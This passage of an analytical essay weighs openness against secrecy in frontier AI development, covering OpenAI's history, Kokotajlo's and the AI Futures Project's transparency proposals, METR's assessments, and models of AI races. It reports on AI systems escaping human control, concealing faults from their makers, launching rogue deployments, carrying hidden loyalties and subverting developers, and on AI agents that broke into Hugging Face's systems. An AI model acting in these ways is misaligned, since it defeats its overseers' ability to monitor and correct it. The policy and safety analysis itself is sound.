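Musk and Altman also hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom called one version of this hope, in which other AIs contain a system that escapes human control, "quite problematic". Having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will protect people. He compared our position to that of the other human-like species that once shared the planet with our ancestors and gained little from our ancestors' competition with one another.

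His more specific objection was that AIs built from the same code may all contain the same flaw. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories can build on published code more easily than they can invent their own.

Suppose ten AIs each have a 10% chance of a flaw that makes them escape control. If the flaws are independent, the chance that more than half of the AIs fail is about one in 7,000, so a well-behaved majority will almost certainly remain to contain the rest. If all ten come from the same code and share any flaw it has, there is a 10% chance that they all fail and nothing is left to contain them.

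Shared code also has an advantage. If the ten systems have independent flaws, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, compared with 10% if they share a design. If a single escaped AI would be a catastrophe, ten copies of one design are safer than ten different designs. Different designs are safer only if the other systems can contain the one that fails. Musk and Altman were counting on this, so anyone who makes their argument has reason to worry about shared code.

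Developers do often build on the same few models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that people who want a model they can modify and run themselves increasingly start with the Chinese families Qwen or DeepSeek. It also reports that independent testers found these models much easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Products built on them could inherit this weakness unless someone corrects it. This is a much milder failure than an AI escaping human control, but it could spread in the way Bostrom described.

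Bostrom described conditions under which many AIs might help. Even if they shared a design, they would need different goals, and no AI or coalition of AIs could be strong enough to seize control. They might then compete to serve people as companies compete for customers. He doubted this balance would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. Without one, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever great power looked likely to win.

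### How OpenAI turned away from openness

OpenAI built its public identity on openness, but its founders never intended to publish everything unconditionally. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from June 2015, six months before the launch, in which Altman told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. But in the December interview with Levy, he said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

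Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's main rival, Google's DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might increase the danger. He linked to Alexander's essay. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever replied with the email in which he argued for sharing less over time. Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, so it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis had written.

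The founders did not entirely hide this reservation. In March 2016 another co-founder, Greg Brockman, drafted answers for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might not immediately share a dangerous technology later. That month, Krakovna quoted an OpenAI researcher who had told an interviewer that the company shared its work by default but had no obligation to, and that in this sense its name was "a misnomer".

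The cost of computing power then gave OpenAI another reason to become less open. OpenAI (2024) recounts that in early 2017 its leaders realised that building AGI would take computing power costing billions of dollars a year. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that rivals could copy any published algorithm almost immediately, and that algorithms were of little use without enough computing power. He warned that if OpenAI could not compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", even though the founders had set up an open laboratory partly to stop Google from dominating AI.

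By April 2018 OpenAI was drafting a charter that said it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this, while it planned to share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise capital. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, later sued, claiming that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest backer (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI published Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, "Yup".

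The emails support OpenAI's claim that Musk knew it might stop sharing its science. They do not show whether OpenAI stopped for safety or for profit, since both were reasons to do so. They also support Bostrom's warning that a developer who can stop sharing at any time has made no credible promise to share.

OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2. Altman told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one came close to matching the company's closed model o4-mini, and was developed with techniques informed by its most advanced internal systems, which OpenAI did not release.

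### Who defends openness in 2026

Large companies are now among the most prominent defenders of open models. In July 2026, more than seventy of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They acknowledged that these models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need AI as capable as their attackers'.

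Hugging Face had a practical example. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that summer, it tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on, and Google can support open weights in general while keeping its strongest models closed.

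Mozilla argues that people need AI models they can own. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that is building speech models for the Māori language, which no company has much commercial reason to serve. He also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. He argues that neither could have rented such tools. Krikorian compares closed AI with one company's earlier attempt to control how people reached the web, which is why Mozilla exists.

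Others fear governments more than companies. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that restricting open models would harm innovation and liberty more than the models do, and could make it easier for a government to interfere with access to information. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published by the Journal of Democracy, presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. Activists who run a model on their own computer do not depend on a company that a government could order to cut off access.

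Most of these defenders want less openness than the 2016 petitioners did. Hibbard and Goertzel wanted the public to see how developers build AI, while the companies' letter defends the right to publish finished weights, which reveal little about how the developer made them. Krikorian's example of fuller openness is a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

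The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk assessment. These models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little help to competitors who want to copy the laboratories' best work. The institute believes such models are possible but concedes that the range that meets all three conditions may be narrow.

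## The case for disclosing capabilities and safety evidence while guarding the models

Under the Manhattan Institute's bargain, American companies would still eventually publish the weights of capable models. A third position is that developers should keep the weights of the most powerful models private but tell the public what those models can do and why they consider them safe. Its supporters agree with advocates of secrecy that careless or malicious groups should not have the models, and with advocates of openness that a closed organisation is a poor judge of its own safety.

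Bostrom came close to this position. He judged each kind of openness separately and thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", at least if it did not give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance, because it helps projects whose aims many people share. He suggested that developers might own shares in one another, since a company that expects to benefit even if its rival wins has less reason to cut corners, or that a neutral third party might monitor progress at several of them. He thought publishing code and science would be harmful near the end of development, because it would tighten the race. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might also make developers race harder, a risk discussed in the next section.

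Some of these judgments depend on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and superintelligence might greatly lengthen lives, so someone who puts living people first has a reason to favour whatever speeds it up. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations cares more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good on both views, while openness about code looked worse on the second.

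He also pointed out that people can prepare for advanced AI if they know developers' plans and capabilities, without seeing any code. The middle position relies on this difference. A test score can show that a model is able to break into computer networks without revealing how to train one like it. Safety evidence is harder to separate from trade secrets, because the reasons for trusting a model often depend on how its developer trained it.

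### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness in AGI development was bad for humanity. He explained why he had changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up drastically within a few years.

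His argument starts from a forecast that there is a good chance someone will train AGI before 2030, and that the project's leaders will keep it secret for as long as they can while they use it to automate their research. They would fear that disclosure could cause a public backlash, push rivals to race harder, or help opponents get the project shut down.

Under those conditions, he expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether to trust the AI. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These officials and executives might have to decide, for example, whether the AI should side with the company or the government if the two disagreed, or whether to spend a great deal of time and money retraining an apparently well-behaved system so that people could monitor its thoughts.

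Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved even if the company's leaders have bad intentions, because a whistleblower might persuade an uninformed president to close the project, while a president who was already a partner would see the whistleblower as a traitor. But a president lacks the expertise to judge whether the system is safe, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them might leak.

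He then argues that such a small group would probably miss something. Engineers can repair ordinary faults in an AI as they find them, but some faults lead the AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once an AI is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their systems, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo compares this with SpaceX, whose engineers know the laws of physics and simulate each launch of their largest rocket in detail, yet still see rockets blow up for reasons they did not foresee. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will learn. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a superhuman AI whose makers wrongly believe it has the goals they intended.

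If the project succeeds, the same few people would control an AI far more capable than anyone else's and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a more ordinary temptation, in which they fear being tried for reckless decisions they made during the project and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. Secrecy therefore does harm whether or not the developers solve the control problem, because solving it makes the political problem worse.

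The step in the argument about unseen errors depends on how much extra reviewers help. Suppose each person who studies a model has a one in 500 chance of finding a particular concealed fault. Thirty insiders would together have about a 6% chance of finding it. If ten thousand outsiders had access and only one in twenty looked seriously, those five hundred would have about a 63% chance. But this assumes they can see the evidence that would expose the fault. If that evidence is in the training records, having more people question the finished model would help little.

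Kokotajlo had opposed openness because he expected it to cause an intense race that the least careful developer would win. By 2025 he thought the race was happening anyway, and that rivals would go about as fast as they could whatever the leader announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out, as the Soviet Union had about the Manhattan Project. He had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between publishing weights and code and revealing nothing. He had also assumed that the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to reach AGI first, but he now thought even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

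His remedies begin with a public promise from chief executives not to train AGI in secret even if they could. Once their models passed a set threshold, companies would publish their best internal scores on every important capability, either by their own commitment or because governments required it. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model a company was still using internally, so that they could look for faults and do safety research. Each company would also publish a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It would keep the safety case up to date and invite public comment, and its employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

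Kokotajlo admits that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions. He hopes they would decide better after hearing many more critics, and that a tiny group would find it harder to seize power if the rest of society knew what was happening. He is less confident in these remedies than in his diagnosis.

He also thinks that companies and governments exaggerate the harm of such disclosure, because China would learn most of it through spying. This doesn't answer the worry about domestic competitors, who probably spy on each other less. They can learn from a published score that something is possible, and the score helps them raise money to attempt it. They might also use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique called distillation. Close monitoring would make distillation difficult, since ten thousand researchers are few enough for a company to check for suspicious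 use, but it wouldn't stop rivals from learning from the scores.

### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the agreement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to give the world time to prepare, since the project's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

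Plan A includes a much stronger form of disclosure, which the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Outsiders would see nearly everything that AI researchers see, including code, training methods and experimental results, and could run the same experiments themselves. The main exceptions are customer data and the weights, which not even the developers' own staff could view or copy directly.

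Under Plan A, developers would do their research in special data centres, where members of the public could buy computing time on the same terms as employees. Only about one megabyte a second could leave each site, to make the weights harder to smuggle out. A thief using all of that bandwidth could still remove a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in about twelve days, so the limit protects the weights only if someone also checks what is going out. Plan A would copy everything that leaves into a public database, which would help outsiders make those checks.

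The AI Futures Project compared this regime with two more secretive ones that would also let the United States and China inspect each other's research, and roughly guessed the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under each.

| Regime | Who could inspect the research | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, who may come and go; others get partly redacted reports | 47% |
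| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors on site, who may not leave or send information out | 14% |

If these guesses are right, moving from filtered to total transparency would leak another 20 percentage points of algorithmic progress and let anyone check the developers' safety arguments. But the AI Futures Project says it has no special expertise in security, and the comparison is sensitive to its estimate for filtered transparency. If good vetting and redaction could hold those leaks to 20%, total transparency would leak another 47 points.

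Its main reason for accepting the leaks is that governments would otherwise regulate AI badly. Under filtered transparency, officials would depend on a small circle of experts, many of them employed by the companies being regulated. Publication would let independent scientists, courts and journalists check what those experts told the government. It would also create a public record of every stage of training, which would make it much harder for a company or government to train an AI with a hidden loyalty, such as one that secretly favours its makers in a political crisis.

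Bostrom's objection to sharing algorithms applies fully here, since every developer would have the same methods. Plan A addresses it with the agreement between governments, which would limit how fast anyone could proceed. Regulators would steer developers away from finding better algorithms and towards making progress with more computing power, which is easier to count. A company that adopted total research transparency on its own today would have no such protection and would mostly help its rivals.

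One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan dangerous even with the agreement. The commenter argued that free publication makes it likely that someone will find and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. The commenter proposed instead that Chinese officials work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, that only researchers with a security clearance be allowed to learn the latest methods, and that leaking them be a serious crime.

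Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and either could secretly run it. The first commenter agreed that this would still be very bad, and mainly hoped that restrictions would delay the discovery. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter controls if there were the political will, but that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases. Much depends on whether a breakthrough could work without large amounts of compute. If it could, publication would make it available to everyone, and no inspector could find all the computers able to run it.

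Total transparency might also discourage some safety research, because a company that had to publish every result might avoid experiments likely to make its models look bad. It might run those experiments if only a few auditors would see the results.

### What METR learned from limited access

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defended total research transparency on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, soon after Plan A appeared. She had just helped find out how much evaluators can learn when companies control what they see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

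METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but not the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to remove it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

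Cotra complains about the limits on what METR could ask. The evaluators had to decide in advance how to structure their argument, then write questions with an obvious connection to the risk that an AI might act against its developer's wishes. They could ask whether a model's architecture let it reason in something other than human language, and all four companies said that theirs did not. But they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. One of Cotra's friends compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

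Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them, and the companies could then redact the answers. For months only a tiny group at METR could discuss the evidence. Once the redactions were finished, the group could consult more colleagues, who raised many considerations it had missed. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that small groups overlook things, and this group consisted of independent specialists with no product to sell.

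Cotra also thinks that full transparency would make rules easier to enforce. Regulators would not need to define every forbidden practice precisely, because researchers at rival companies could see a developer breaking the spirit of a rule and say so at once.

METR was frank about its compromises. Any company could have left the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether others started and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also avoided inviting comparisons between them. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, and METR stands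 by its findings about four leading developers, which it reached with limited access.

More access would mean more material to read, a difficulty that Cotra's account leaves out. The people who investigated OpenAI's systems after the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one investigator said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Total research transparency would release far more material and bring in far more readers, but many of them would rely on the same kind of AI and might miss the same things.

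### Evaluators inside the companies

Cotra expects that the world will probably have to settle for less than total transparency and rely on outside auditors. Companies have started to move in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give a team of independent evaluators "employee-like access", much as some banking regulators place supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

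METR was the first independent evaluator to get inside access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the redactions are excessive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

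These terms resolve much of Cotra's complaint, since METR no longer needs to write all its questions in advance. Two of the old limits remain. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team must work in isolation, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its material. Anthropic also withholds architecture, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. But architecture determines whether a model can reason in something other than human language, so METR may still have to take the company's word on that question.

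OpenAI's programme gives outsiders less access. In November it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

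In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

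OpenAI has also adopted a version of Kokotajlo's safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from OpenAI, the company had introduced them by November and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. Its safety advisers may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Kokotajlo wanted a document anyone could read and criticise, so that the judgement would not rest with insiders alone.

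Apollo's task shows how outsiders might test such an argument. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is only as credible as the fourth. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has attempted subversion. A clean record reduces that to about 2% if the monitors would catch nine such models in ten, but only to about 15% if they would catch three in ten. Readers who see the clean record but not the evidence about the monitors cannot tell which figure applies, so redacting that evidence could remove most of the report's value.

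All of these arrangements are voluntary. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would limit the speed of development and require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. Such a law could prevent a company from quietly leaving an assessment, which METR's pilot allowed.

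It might do less about companies that comply grudgingly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant developer would find hard to game. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside panel similarly found that the safety policies developers already publish have "weak teeth", though companies keep updating them.

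Evaluators with real access could at least check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. A METR employee inside Anthropic might be able to confirm both dates without revealing anything about how the model works.

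### The price of full disclosure, and the deal behind it

A company can keep most of its trade secrets when evaluators work under confidentiality agreements, but not under total research transparency. Cotra admits that total transparency would force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. Bostrom set out the standard economic objection, which goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, that firms invest in new ideas partly because they expect to profit from owning them. Some incentive would remain, since a company can profit from a short head start, or from chips and services that become more valuable when everyone has the algorithms. A fall in investment would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants faster progress, but it is partly a benefit for Plan A, because the AI Futures Project wants companies to stop racing for better algorithms.

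Cotra also concedes that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It would keep some of its advantage in compute, although Plan A would regulate that too. By Bostrom's reasoning, a lead gives a careful developer time to pause, so giving it away improves safety only if an agreement makes everyone pause.

*AI 2040: Plan A* would enforce the agreement by letting each country cripple the other's AI hardware, though doing so would mean losing its own. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes, which a treaty normally supplies. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think it dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to a ban. The critic doubts that either government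 would expose its economy to such a risk without knowing how the next dispute would be resolved. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning sign for dangerous AI would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. In the scenario, China signs because it is falling behind, but the critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and thinks Chinese leaders may not see this as a mortal threat, given their country's strength in manufacturing and energy. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since whichever side is falling behind gains more from one. The team member also argued that research transparency would be better than the present situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose.

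The critic's last objection is that Plan A would let governments monitor almost everything people do with AI, in a world where most work and politics would involve it. The plan would cap use that leaves no stored record at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), while up to a hundred billion could run without that protection. The Plan A team said the plan would still work with far more private use and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. Another commenter answered that governments strong enough to carry out the plan would have every reason to drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

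The critic did support two of the AI Futures Project's ideas that a country could adopt without a treaty. One would limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of those it offers to the public, and the other would let outsiders learn how developers train their models.

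## Does knowing what rivals are doing make the race safer?

Whatever a developer discloses to the public, it also discloses to its competitors. Bostrom worried that developers would race harder if they could see how close their rivals were. Others hope that companies would dare to slow down if they could check that their rivals had slowed down too. Mathematical models of these two situations seem to produce opposite results about whether such information makes the race safer, mainly because the developers in them learn different things. In one model they learn how capable their rivals are, while in the others they learn whether a rival has stopped or changed its pace.

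### Seeing how close a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are:

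- 1 for a team that builds an AI that works;
- 1 − *e* for a team that loses to a rival whose AI works;
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster.

The number *e* measures the enmity between the teams. If it is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, skipping precautions rarely makes up for being less capable.

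Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. One example is two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. A team that cut safety slightly would be a little more likely to win, but its AI would be more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects cancel out, so the team gains nothing.

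A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *x*/2. Weak teams take more risks because they expect to lose otherwise. The winner is usually one of the stronger teams, which limits the average risk of disaster to 1/3.

When every team's capability is public, the leader knows the gap Δ between itself and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would also be below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/*e* and no further. The average risk of disaster is now 5/12, or about 42%.

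Suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. The stronger team wins in every case, but the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 25% if each knows only its own, and 60% if both are public. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, making both capabilities public would lower the risk from 25% to zero, because the leader would see a gap of 1.2 and take full precautions. Making them public is more dangerous on average because the gap is usually small. With two random teams and *µ* = 2, the gap is less than 1 in three out of four races, and the leader cuts its precautions in all of those.

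Their equations give different results for other kinds of race.

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill matters less, as in the third race. There, a leader that can see it is ahead by 0.5 takes full precautions, while a leader that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above two thirds.

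With five teams, information makes little difference, and the number of teams matters much more. This is a stronger argument for secrecy about methods, if that secrecy keeps the number of teams down, than for secrecy about progress.

Total ignorance is the safest condition in all four races, but developers can no longer choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it in 2013, when they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies now measure their models on shared benchmarks and can try their competitors' products. They can still decide whether to reveal their unreleased models. In Armstrong and colleagues' equations, that choice changes the danger modestly, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. A footnote in their paper acknowledges that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.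 The equations leave this out because each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard.

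Their model has two firms. Each advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops, after which it cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology, never falls as that technology advances, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

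Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point. A firm gains from continuing as long as its own progress raises its profits at a higher rate than the hazard. Once the hazard catches up, the firm would rather stop even if its rival stood still. It can stop at this point without fear of being left behind, because it knows its rival will notice and also want to stop.

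The limit can still be very dangerous. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year, and the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at 40% a year. Both firms then stop after about four years, with a 63% chance of disaster by then. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop after 2.3 years, with a 31% chance of disaster. Neither will stop that early alone, because the other would carry on and take the lead. The firms also count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and would stop sooner if they cared about everyone else's losses.

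When rivals learn late that a firm has stopped, that firm falls behind in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, even where it would not be one if firms could see each other perfectly. If the delay is short and certain other conditions hold, the firms still overshoot the limit, but by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the average delay.

### Trust, and why faster detection can backfire

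Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm doubt whether its rival is rational. A rational firm has the payoffs described above, while a "crazy" one never stops whatever happens. For this part they keep the hazard constant, and high enough that two rational firms would both want to stop at once if each knew the other would. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

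- With low trust, every equilibrium has both firms racing forever, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- With high trust, two rational firms might still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

In their numerical example, the hazard is one disaster a year on average, progress affects profits at the same rates as above, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. The model does not specify its unit of time, so years are only one way to read it. If a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, trust is low when the probability that the rival is rational is below about 9%, and high when it is above about 17%. These thresholds are low because a firm that keeps racing can expect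 only about a year before disaster, so even a small chance that its rival will stop is worth the risk of stopping.

Firms can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it can also undermine trust in an agreement to stop together, because it makes breaking the agreement more attractive. A firm can continue past the agreed moment until it confirms that the other has stopped, and it runs less extra risk if confirmation comes quickly.

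The following table applies their formulas to firms that think there is an 8% chance the rival is rational. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop at the agreed moment | Carry on until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
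| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

In this example, when a firm takes 40 months to notice that a rival has stopped, keeping an agreement to stop is worth slightly more than breaking it, so rational firms can stop together. The agreement fails once the delay falls below about 28 months. At twelve months, breaking it is worth more than keeping it, and stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so no firm stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile once the delay falls below about seven months, so at four months rational firms again have a reason to stop.

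The recovery is only partial. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, and news of its rival arrives four months late, the chance that two rational firms never stop could still be as high as 66%. Instant news would reduce that maximum only to 30%. Raising that trust from 8% to 50%, with the same four-month delay, would reduce it to about 0.5%. At these values, raising trust lowers the maximum far more than speeding up detection does.

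Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the lesson of the model to be "trust, but verify". He writes in *Import AI 468* that slowing down will require ways for companies to share information and tools to verify it. This reading is reasonable when trust is high or detection is very fast. But in the conditions shown in the table, a modest improvement in verification would make things worse, and companies that distrust each other might get only a modest improvement.

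### Which model fits AI better

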